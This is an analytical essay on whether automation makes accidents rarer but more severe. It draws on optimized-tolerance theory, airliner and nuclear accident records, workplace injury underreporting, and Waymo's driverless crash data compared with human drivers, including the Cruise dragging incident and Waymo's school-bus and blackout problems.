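Their main example is an idealized forest. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The forester can leave gaps as firebreaks, but each gap means fewer trees. To save the most timber, the forester puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. This produces small blocks of trees in the dangerous areas and large blocks in the safe ones.

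*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) calculates the best size for each block. In a two-dimensional forest, the best area is proportional to the density of sparks to the power −2/3, so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best block is 100 times as large. With these blocks, most fires are small and a few are very large, and the distribution of fire sizes has a Pareto tail even if the positions of the sparks follow a bell curve.

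Carlson and Doyle's companion letter, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, compares this forest with one whose trees stand at random. The designed forest has more trees, and its fires are much smaller on average. But if sparks start to land evenly, large fires become more common than small ones, because a large block is a bigger target. One misplaced tree in a firebreak can also let a fire through to the next block. Small changes like these make little difference to the random forest.

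The theory therefore supports a narrower claim than Model 3 requires. Tuning the forest makes it more vulnerable to changed conditions and design flaws, but does not make fires worse while conditions stay as expected. A designer can reduce this vulnerability by accepting a lower yield.

Newman and colleagues mainly object that the heavy tail depends on a forester who just adds up the trees lost. A forester who gives extra weight to large losses will avoid very large blocks, which cuts off the tail. In a simulated forest, strong risk aversion lowered the average yield only from 90.4% to 88.8%. The loss of yield could be larger in other systems, but in this one a few more firebreaks would remove most of the risk of disaster.

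The predictions also fit real forests poorly. Newman and colleagues calculate a tail index of 1.5 for the model, compared with about 0.5 for real forest fires, which have a much heavier tail. Carlson and Doyle wrote that their forest was "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) adds that many complex systems have no single designer. They result from separate decisions by people pursuing their own interests, who may have little reason to pay for a firebreak that mainly protects a neighbour.

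A Pareto tail in accident records would not confirm the theory, because other processes can produce one too. Its absence would not refute the theory either, because optimized systems can have other heavy-tailed distributions, depending on what their designers optimize (*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, 2013). A better test would be whether the largest failures came from causes that designers had considered unlikely, and whether small changes in conditions had large effects.

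#### What data would confirm Model 3

To confirm Model 3, researchers would need damage records from before and after a protection was introduced, with the same minimum event size and equally complete reporting. If people report fewer of the small events, the tail looks heavier than it is. Comparing these systems with similar ones that did not get the protection would help show whether the protection caused the change.

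The records would also have to be long, because estimates of the tail index are often rough. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) gives estimates from 0.40 to 0.78 for 125 nuclear incidents that each cost over $10 million, depending on where the tail is assumed to start. With an index of 0.78, about 3% of events do more than 100 times the minimum harm, and with an index of 0.40, about 16% do.

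## What accident records show

Aviation has some of the longest and most complete accident records of any industry. Since the 1960s, airliners have become far more automated, while fatal accidents have become fewer, they make up a smaller share of all accidents, and fewer people die in them. All three versions of the worry are therefore false for airliners as a whole. Nuclear power fits the worry better, although its record depends heavily on two disasters. Some workplace statistics also seem to fit, probably in large part because many minor injuries go unreported.

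### Airliners

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers large commercial jets since 1959, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union. It defines an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The table combines its figures with those from the 2016 edition.

| | 1959–2005 | 2006–2015 | 2016–2025 |
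|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1,532 | 386 | 306 |
| Fatal accidents | 554 | 65 | 31 |
| Fatal share of accidents | 36% | 17% | 10% |
| Fatal accidents a year | 11.8 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Deaths on board a year | 563 | 319 | 112 |
| Deaths on board per fatal accident | 48 | 49 | 36 |

The number of fatal accidents halved from the first of the last two decades to the second, and deaths fell by 65%. Airlines made 22% more flights in the second decade, so the risk of a fatal accident on each flight also fell.

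The share of accidents that are fatal might have fallen only because airlines now record more of their minor accidents. Hull losses, in which the aircraft is beyond economic repair, are harder to overlook, and their fatal share has fallen too. People died in 55% of hull losses up to 2005, 35% in the next decade and 30% in the most recent one. But Airbus points out in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) that owners write off old aircraft after damage they would have repaired on a new one, so an ageing fleet can also lower this share by adding hull losses in which nobody dies.

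The fall in deaths per fatal accident, from 49 to 36, is less certain. Boeing leaves out crashes that investigators have not explained, including some of the deadliest. The middle column omits Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board, and the last omits Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board. Including them gives 52 deaths per fatal accident in the earlier decade and 42 in the later one. That is still a fall, but a few more large crashes in the later decade would have reversed it.

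The average fatal accident on a passenger flight killed 58 people up to 2005, 65 in the next decade, and 44 in the decade after that. An analysis of passenger flights alone, done in 2016, would therefore have found that severity was rising.

Single years are even less reliable. The airline association IATA counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Two crashes, the one in India and a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, accounted for 305 of the 394 deaths, so these figures are weak evidence that failures are becoming rarer but more severe.

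### Aircraft size and survival

The number of deaths in a crash depends on both what went wrong and how many people were on board. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang argued that a crash into a mountain that kills everyone on board is no worse a safety failure with 150 passengers than with 50. They also thought that a crash that kills 18 of 18 passengers should count for more than one that kills 18 of 104, since the second airline may have evacuated its passengers well.

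One way to measure the risk of flying is to count each accident by the fraction of passengers it kills, so an accident that kills a fifth of them counts as 0.2. The sum of these fractions divided by the number of flights is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die. From 1987 to 1996, the large established US airlines had 15 fatal accidents on 44.7 million domestic flights. The fractions added up to 6.63, so the average fatal accident killed 44% of the passengers. The risk was about 1 in 6.5 million per flight.

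Airliners are larger and fuller than they were in the 1960s. If nothing else had changed, deaths per fatal accident would have risen, and the rise might have been blamed on automation. Instead, the average stayed level and then fell, so the typical fatal accident now probably kills a smaller fraction of the people on board. Part of the recent fall comes from a larger share of fatal accidents in which the aircraft had no substantial damage. These made up six of the 31 fatal accidents since 2016, compared with eight of 65 in the decade before.

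In US airline accidents between 1983 and 2000, more than 95% of the people on board survived, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Survivability of Accidents Involving U.S. Air Carrier Operations, 1983–2000* (2001). Fire-resistant materials and better evacuations make accidents less severe whether or not pilots have become worse at taking over from automation, so they could hide a decline in pilots' skill.

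Barnett and Wang's figures also show why the worry seemed reasonable when Wiener wrote about it. For the same group of US airlines, the risk per flight was about 1 in 10.5 million from 1977 to 1986 and about 60% higher in the following decade, when computerized cockpits were spreading. But there were so few accidents that chance could easily explain the difference, and Barnett and Wang concluded that there was no clear evidence of change in either direction.

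Later data showed no sign yet of the floor that Amalberti expected. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) describes a study by Barnett, which found that the worldwide risk per passenger had fallen by nearly a factor of three in the latest decade, faster than before. In the safest group of countries, one passenger died for every 33.1 million boardings between 2008 and 2017.

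### Loss of control

If pilots are losing the ability to take over, the effect should be clearest in accidents where the crew lose control of an aircraft that has not failed. Boeing attributes 44% of deaths on board from 2006 to 2015 to loss of control (1,396 of 3,191), and 38% in the next decade (428 of 1,115). Loss of control caused about a fifth of fatal accidents in both periods. Airbus, which classifies accidents differently, attributes 32% of fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025 to loss of control, more than to any other cause.

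The trend in loss of control's share of deaths depends on how Boeing classifies a single crash. Its tables list the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX accident, which killed 157 people, as a system failure. If it counted as loss of control, the share would have risen, to 52% for the last decade. The number of loss-of-control deaths would still have fallen by more than half.

MCAS set off the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, almost a third of the onboard deaths in the decade's 31 fatal accidents. So automation can account for a large part of an industry's remaining harm even as total harm falls.

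### Nuclear power

Nuclear power accidents have become less frequent, but those that do happen are much more likely to be extremely costly. Wheatley and colleagues (2017) analysed the costs of 175 incidents and accidents. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million has fallen since the 1970s. It dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and then settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide.

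After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the median cost of an event fell by a factor of about 3.5, which suggests that the industry got better at preventing or containing moderate damage. But the largest losses now followed an extremely heavy Pareto tail, with an index between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima, the Japanese plant that a tsunami disabled in 2011, together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

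Wheatley and colleagues also think the very largest accidents, which they call "dragon kings", are worse than even this tail would predict. In their account, an accident that gets far enough out of hand enters a runaway phase in which the damage grows much further. They found signs of this in the amounts of radiation released as well as in the costs, so the evidence does not depend entirely on how economists price a disaster.

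The published version is somewhat less alarming than the draft.

| | 2015 draft | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index after Three Mile Island | 0.55 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Costly accidents per reactor per year | 0.002–0.003 | About 0.003 |
| Share of all damage | Fukushima: 60% | Chernobyl and Fukushima: over 80% |
| Time for a 50% chance of another Fukushima, or worse | 50 years | 60–150 years |
| Time for a 50% chance of another Three Mile Island, or worse | 10 years | 10–20 years |

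The distribution still had a heavy tail after revision, but the forecast for the next large disaster changed considerably, as one would expect when two events make up most of the total.

Of the three claims, the one about the share of accidents that are severe has the most support, since the typical accident became cheaper while the largest became far more expensive. The evidence that severe accidents became more numerous is weak. Both of the largest disasters happened after 1979, but so did most of the world's reactor operation. If seven eighths of that operation came after 1979 and the risk per reactor stayed constant, both disasters would fall in that period about three times in four. The claim about total harm also depends on these two accidents, without which the total would be less than a fifth as large.

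The costs are also uncertain. The cost of a nuclear accident depends on how much land the government evacuates, how thoroughly it cleans up and what the land was worth, so two identical releases of radiation could have very different costs. Three Mile Island is a natural dividing line, but choosing the line after seeing the data makes it easier to find a change in the record.

The nuclear industry's own scale for events stops at 7, the level assigned to both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that these accidents would need a level of 10 or 11 to be consistent with their costs. Averaging the official levels would therefore greatly understate how much the worst accidents contribute to the total cost.

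Later work suggests that the main danger comes from outside the operators' control. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) combined models of how a plant fails with a much larger set of accident precursors, which are events that could have developed into an accident but did not. They attributed 95% of the risk to external factors, such as the tsunami that cut off the power the Fukushima plant needed for cooling.

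If this is right, fading skill and inattention can explain only a small part of the tail of severe nuclear accidents. But operators still matter after an earthquake or flood, so a model that classifies risk by what started the accident could underestimate their role. Sornette also co-wrote the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent.

Sornette and Ayoub calculated that new designs addressing these external factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years of worldwide operation. The earlier study's forecast is equivalent to one every 87 to 216 years on average. New designs might therefore make such accidents about 1.5 to 3.5 times rarer, although the two estimates come from different methods.

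### Do fewer reported injuries mean more deaths?

Dekker and Pitzer cite two results that seem to show severe failures rising as small ones fall. One is a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and death rates in Finland, which they interpret to mean that "the fewer incidents a construction site reported, the higher its fatality rate". The other is that passengers face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents. If both were true, a company that worked to eliminate minor accidents might be making fatal ones more likely.

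*Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) examined Finnish national figures for construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, but did not compare construction sites. Fatal and non-fatal accident rates moved in opposite directions in both industries, but the relationship was statistically significant only in construction. The death rate in construction also rose as the volume of building fell.

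Fifteen years of national data cannot show that a site with few incidents is dangerous. Two series that drift in opposite directions over 15 years will have a strong negative correlation even if neither affects the other. A building slump could also affect both fatal and non-fatal figures, for instance by changing which firms survive and how willing workers are to report an injury. Saloniemi and Oksanen thought their result supported the idea that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes, but they also warned that the non-fatal figures partly reflect how people produce accident statistics.

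The airline result is weaker still. Barnett and Wang compared major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996 and found that the correlation between an airline's rate of non-fatal events and its passengers' risk of death was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Neither correlation was statistically significant, because with around ten airlines it would have to be stronger than about −0.6.

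Barnett and Wang also found that the differences in death risk between airlines could be due to chance. USAir accounted for more than half of total risk among the large established airlines from 1987 to 1996, but a group of equally safe airlines would produce a result this uneven about one time in nine. In the previous decade, USAir had been much safer than the others. If an airline's death rate over a few years is mostly luck, it is weak evidence about the effect of having few incidents. Barnett and Wang concluded only that non-fatal events are a poor guide to the risk of death, and did not claim that incidents make an airline safer.

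Better evidence of a negative correlation comes from American construction. Mendeloff and Burns (2013) found correlations between −0.30 and −0.70 across US states in *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa*. In CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, John Mendeloff and Wayne Gray reported a correlation of −0.37 for 24 states from 1996 to 2014. Construction employers in Georgia reported half as many injuries per worker as those in Wisconsin, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high.

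Mendeloff and Gray think the main reason is underreporting. US officials count workplace deaths from several sources, including coroners' reports and newspapers, so a death is hard to hide. Injury figures come from employers, who usually depend on workers to tell them. Injured workers must wait seven days before claiming compensation in some states and three in others. Reported injury rates are 30–40% lower in states with the longer wait, and a waiting period is unlikely to prevent that many accidents.

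Suppose two states each have one death for every 100 injuries. The first has 1,000 injuries and 10 deaths, and its employers report 80% of the injuries. The second is more dangerous, with 1,200 injuries and 12 deaths, but its employers report only 40% of the injuries. Official figures then show 800 injuries and 10 deaths in the first state, and 480 injuries and 12 deaths in the second. The more dangerous state seems to have far fewer accidents, and its accidents seem twice as deadly, although the true number of deaths per injury is the same in both.

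Underreporting alone could produce a negative correlation only if it were related to real danger. Mendeloff and Gray suggest that employers who discourage reporting also tend to care less about safety, and that these employers lose information about hazards they could have fixed. Differences between types of building work don't seem to explain the result, because the negative correlation was even stronger among specialist contractors.

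Underreporting may explain only part of the negative correlation. Mendeloff and Burns found a much smaller negative correlation when they compared fatal and non-fatal falls from heights. The overall pattern may therefore arise partly because the kinds of accident that cause most injuries differ from those that cause most deaths. But workers may also find a bad fall harder to conceal than a strained back, which would fit the underreporting explanation.

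In 1999 opponents of a proposed federal law on workplace safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already required such programmes and had above-average rates of lost workdays. They did not mention that death rates in all three states were well below average.

Companies can create the same distortion by rewarding low injury counts. Dekker and Pitzer cite a US government review in which experts suggested that bonuses for low injury rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries. They also point to the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo oil well, which killed 11 people after six supposedly injury-free years. The low count didn't mean the operation was safe, but one disaster can't show that the low count helped cause the blowout.

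### How much of the change is due to automation?

None of these trends measures the effect of automation directly. Airliners got better autopilots, more reliable engines and better weather radar over the same decades, while training and regulation also improved. Nuclear plants also changed their training, control rooms and rules after Three Mile Island. The Finnish and American construction figures include no measure of automation.

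Airbus comes closer by dividing jets into four generations according to their cockpit technology. The rates are ten-year averages.

| Generation | In service from | Cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 |
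| 4 | 1988 | Computer-controlled flight with protection against stalls | 0.04 |

The first two rates come from earlier decades, because Airbus ends each series when a generation no longer makes a million flights a year. Much of the difference between them and the later rates may reflect how dangerous flying was at the time. The last two rates both cover the decade to 2025 and are easier to compare, although generation 3 aircraft are generally older and may fly for different airlines. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft make 79% of generation 4 flights.

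Boeing's figures for individual models suggest that comparing aircraft by generation overstates the benefit of the newest automation. Airbus places all the later versions of the 737 in generation 3, because they lack the full protections of generation 4. The 737-300, -400 and -500 have had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures. Their successors, the 737-600 to -900, have had fewer than 0.1, and so has the original A320 family, which belongs to generation 4. The newer 737s have about the same record as the A320, even though they lack its stall protection. The comparison is a little unfair to the A320, which entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was riskier.

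The classification also puts the 737 MAX in generation 3, although an automatic function caused both its crashes. Judging by their accident rate, generation 4 aircraft had only about half a dozen fatal accidents in roughly 150 million flights during the decade. Moving the two MAX crashes into generation 4 would raise its rate to about 0.05, still well below generation 3's.

A stronger test is whether a technology reduces the accidents it is meant to prevent more than it reduces others. Since 1958, fatal accidents from loss of control have been 91% less frequent in generation 4 aircraft than in generation 3, and accidents in which the aircraft ran off the runway have been 60% less frequent. If the 60% reduction reflects all the general advantages of generation 4, such as newer aircraft and better airlines, loss-of-control accidents would have fallen to 40% of the generation 3 rate without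 any special protection. They fell to 9%, so the protection may have prevented more than three quarters of the accidents that would have remained. The estimate is rough because some of generation 4's systems also help prevent runway accidents, and weaker airlines may be especially prone to losing control.

Terrain warnings provide a second test. Over the past 20 years, the share of flights on aircraft with modern navigation computers and terrain warnings rose from 68% to 99%, according to Airbus. The rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 94%. If the equipment had prevented every such crash on flights that had it, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have fallen by 97%, since the share of flights without it fell from 32% to 1%. The actual drop was close to that, but training and airports improved too, so the equipment may account for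 only part of the drop.

Terrain warnings are a form of automation, but the crew still flies the aircraft. Evidence that the warnings work therefore can't show whether it is safe for a machine to fly with a person as backup. Stall protection reverses these roles, since the machine corrects the pilot. The accident record supports both technologies better than it supports automation in general.

Accident totals also show only the net effect of automation. If it prevents 100 crashes and causes 10, the total falls by 90. The A320 crashes at Bangalore and Strasbourg are among the 14 fatal hull losses of the original A320 family. Those accidents and the two MAX crashes show that automation causes some disasters, and a falling total is no reason to accept the ones that better design could have prevented.

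## Crashes of driverless cars compared with those of human drivers

Airline records can't separate the machine's performance from the pilots', because every airliner has both. Driverless taxis offer a cleaner test because, unlike the Uber test car in Tempe, they have no operator at the wheel who could lose skill or stop watching. The companies know how many miles their cars drive, and US rules require them to report crashes along with the worst injury in each. Comparing these cars with human drivers can show whether a machine that drives alone crashes less often than people do and whether its crashes are worse, though not how much harm an ill-prepared human backup does.

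Almost all the usable data come from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports from every operator of automated cars since 2021, but it doesn't require operators to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway. Its competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

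### Waymo's crashes by severity

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo has kept updating the comparison, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. "Serious" here means that the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

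| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The reduction grows towards the bottom of the table, as crashes become more severe. It would shrink if automation removed small failures better than severe ones. Crashes without injuries fit the same trend. An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found 63% fewer crashes without injury and 81% fewer with a non-fatal injury, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

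The last row of the table is based on few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the benchmark. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, which is still at least as large as the reduction for injury crashes in general. Waymo had fewer serious crashes per mile, and they also made up a smaller share of its injury crashes, about one in 60 compared with one in 18 for human drivers.

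Waymo's method may miss some serious crashes. Waymo requests a police report only if it reported the injury to NHTSA as serious or fatal, so a crash that Waymo called moderate and the police called serious would not count. But the reduction would fall to 82% only if Waymo had missed about seven such crashes.

Slower streets may explain part of the result. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive, which should remove some of this difference, but not directly for speed limits.

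Another reason driverless crashes injure people less often is that many of the cars are empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while 31 of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using crashes from all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with people in them are counted, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap.

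Miles driven with no one in the car can't explain most of Waymo's reduction in serious crashes. If half of Waymo's miles were driven empty and all three serious crashes involved occupied cars, the rate for occupied cars would be twice the overall rate, but still about 90% below the benchmark. Airbags also open whether or not anyone is in the car.

A careless choice of measure can make driverless crashes look more severe than they are. Researchers often treat a crash as severe if a vehicle was towed, but companies tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. In the federal data, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated car was usually the one hit. When any tow counted, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of the driverless total as of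 the human total. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of these crashes qualified.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

The types of crash help explain why severity falls. The table compares the number of Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected from the benchmark over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
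| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Set off by an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's cars have almost eliminated crashes in which the driver hits a fixed object or drives into crossing traffic. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of these someone else probably hit the Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' sample of two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice. Jang found a similar ratio, about eight to one, for driverless cars of all companies.

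Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, which is evidence against a large increase in such crashes from the cars braking oddly. But the estimate is based on only 13 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to slightly higher.

Head-on crashes are an important exception because they are often deadly. Waymo has had nine in which an airbag opened, compared with the 13 expected from the benchmark, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a car that drives perfectly can be hit by a driver on the wrong side of the road.

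Total harm also depends on how far people travel. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, its cars could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before total harm rose. Waymo puts the limit at an 80% increase in traffic, which is too low if robotaxis replace human-driven cars. But however safe the car is, a robotaxi trip adds some risk if it replaces a train journey or if nobody would otherwise have made it.

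### How fair the comparison is

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because when two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes both vehicles' miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicles with a count of crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police.

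These choices make a large difference. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is about 1.3. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's cars did not drive. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for dense city streets. But Waymo's current rate in the city, 0.67, is about half of even the lower figure.

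Teoh works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. To make the two sets of records comparable, the three researchers read the companies' descriptions of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported 159 of the 736 crashes. Many of the others were scrapes.

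In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

The study relies on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang reports 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model given only the company's description classified just seven of them that way. Readers who rely on these descriptions may therefore underestimate how often the automated car hits the other vehicle. Jang's ratio of one to eight avoids this problem because it comes from the recorded points of contact.

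Some critics think the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Streetsblog makes this objection in the title of *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car "safe", but they defend it as a measure of how people actually drive.

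Insurance data partly answer this objection. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Here too, the reduction was slightly larger for injuries, the more serious outcome. Crashes that other drivers cause affect these figures less, because the claims depend on who is liable.

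Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objected that Waymo had driven only about 0.004% as far as Americans drive in a year (The Verge Today, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, 2026). This proportion matters little for estimating Waymo's crash rate, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had. The small proportion is a better reason to doubt that the results apply elsewhere. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, for example, and its comparison leaves out freeways.

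Older research was less favourable to automation. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose work Jang summarizes, matched 2,100 accidents involving automated cars with 35,113 involving human drivers. Accidents were less likely with automation in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely in turns. The sample mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so some of these accidents happened with a human at the wheel as backup. Jang found that crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The two studies measured different things and neither used mileage, so Abdel-Aty and Ding's result for turns does not contradict Waymo's figures for intersections.

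Waymo may be unusual, which is the best reason not to generalize from its results. Cruise, its main rival until 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample, but without its mileage no one can say whether it was safer than human drivers. A company with a poor safety record has little reason to publish the figures needed to calculate its crash rate.

### Why deaths are still hard to compare

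Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that even a large fleet has few or none. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ, so after n death-free miles we can have confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ

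that the cars are at least that reliable. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had driven just under that distance by the end of June 2026. They have been adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so they have almost certainly passed 275 million since.

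In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count this crash because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo, because it includes freeways and counts deaths rather than the vehicles involved. Data from Teoh and colleagues are a closer match, and show that human drivers on ordinary roads in Waymo's areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

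Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes. If that category is complete, at most about three crashes were fatal. If only one was fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 2% chance of having so few fatal crashes. If two were fatal, the chance would be 6%, and if all three were, 15%. One more fatal crash could therefore determine whether the result is statistically significant. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

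Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its recent pace. It would need even longer if its cars are safer than human drivers, because deaths would be less frequent.

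Simulations also suggest that deaths should fall. Waymo simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is plausible, since the software doesn't speed and can't be impaired by alcohol. But Waymo ran the simulations itself and included only crashes that people caused, so the results can't show what new kinds of fatal crash the software might cause.

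The mileage calculation also treats every mile as equally good evidence about the next one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher argues that a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the evidence from before the cars went on the road. He also points out that past miles are fully relevant only if nothing changes. Waymo changes its software often and combines the miles from all versions. An update could introduce a fault into every car on the same day, and the earlier miles without a death would provide little evidence about that fault.

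### Failures that a human driver would not have

The most damaging driverless crash so far began when a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was supposed to pull over after such collisions, so it drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

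Most human drivers would have known they had just hit someone, and would have stayed where they were or got out to look. The software made the injuries worse by following a rule that is sensible after most collisions. All of Cruise's cars had the same rule, and the company recalled 950 of them. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not fully disclosed the dragging to regulators, and its driverless service never resumed.

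Waymo's cars also shared a fault, though a milder one. In late 2025, Austin school district officials counted at least 19 times that the cars had passed a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. Human drivers do this too, but each for their own reasons, and a fine may teach one of them to stop. Waymo's cars did it because of their software, and some continued after an update meant to fix the problem. In December, the company recalled the software on about 3,000 cars. None of the cars had hit a child, so the fault did not appear in crash statistics, even though it put children in danger every school day.

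On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road until they got an answer. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of them got through, but enough were delayed to block streets across the city.

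Bad weather has had a similar effect. By July 2026 Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta because floods had "stumped" its cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In another 2026 case, more like a human failure, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

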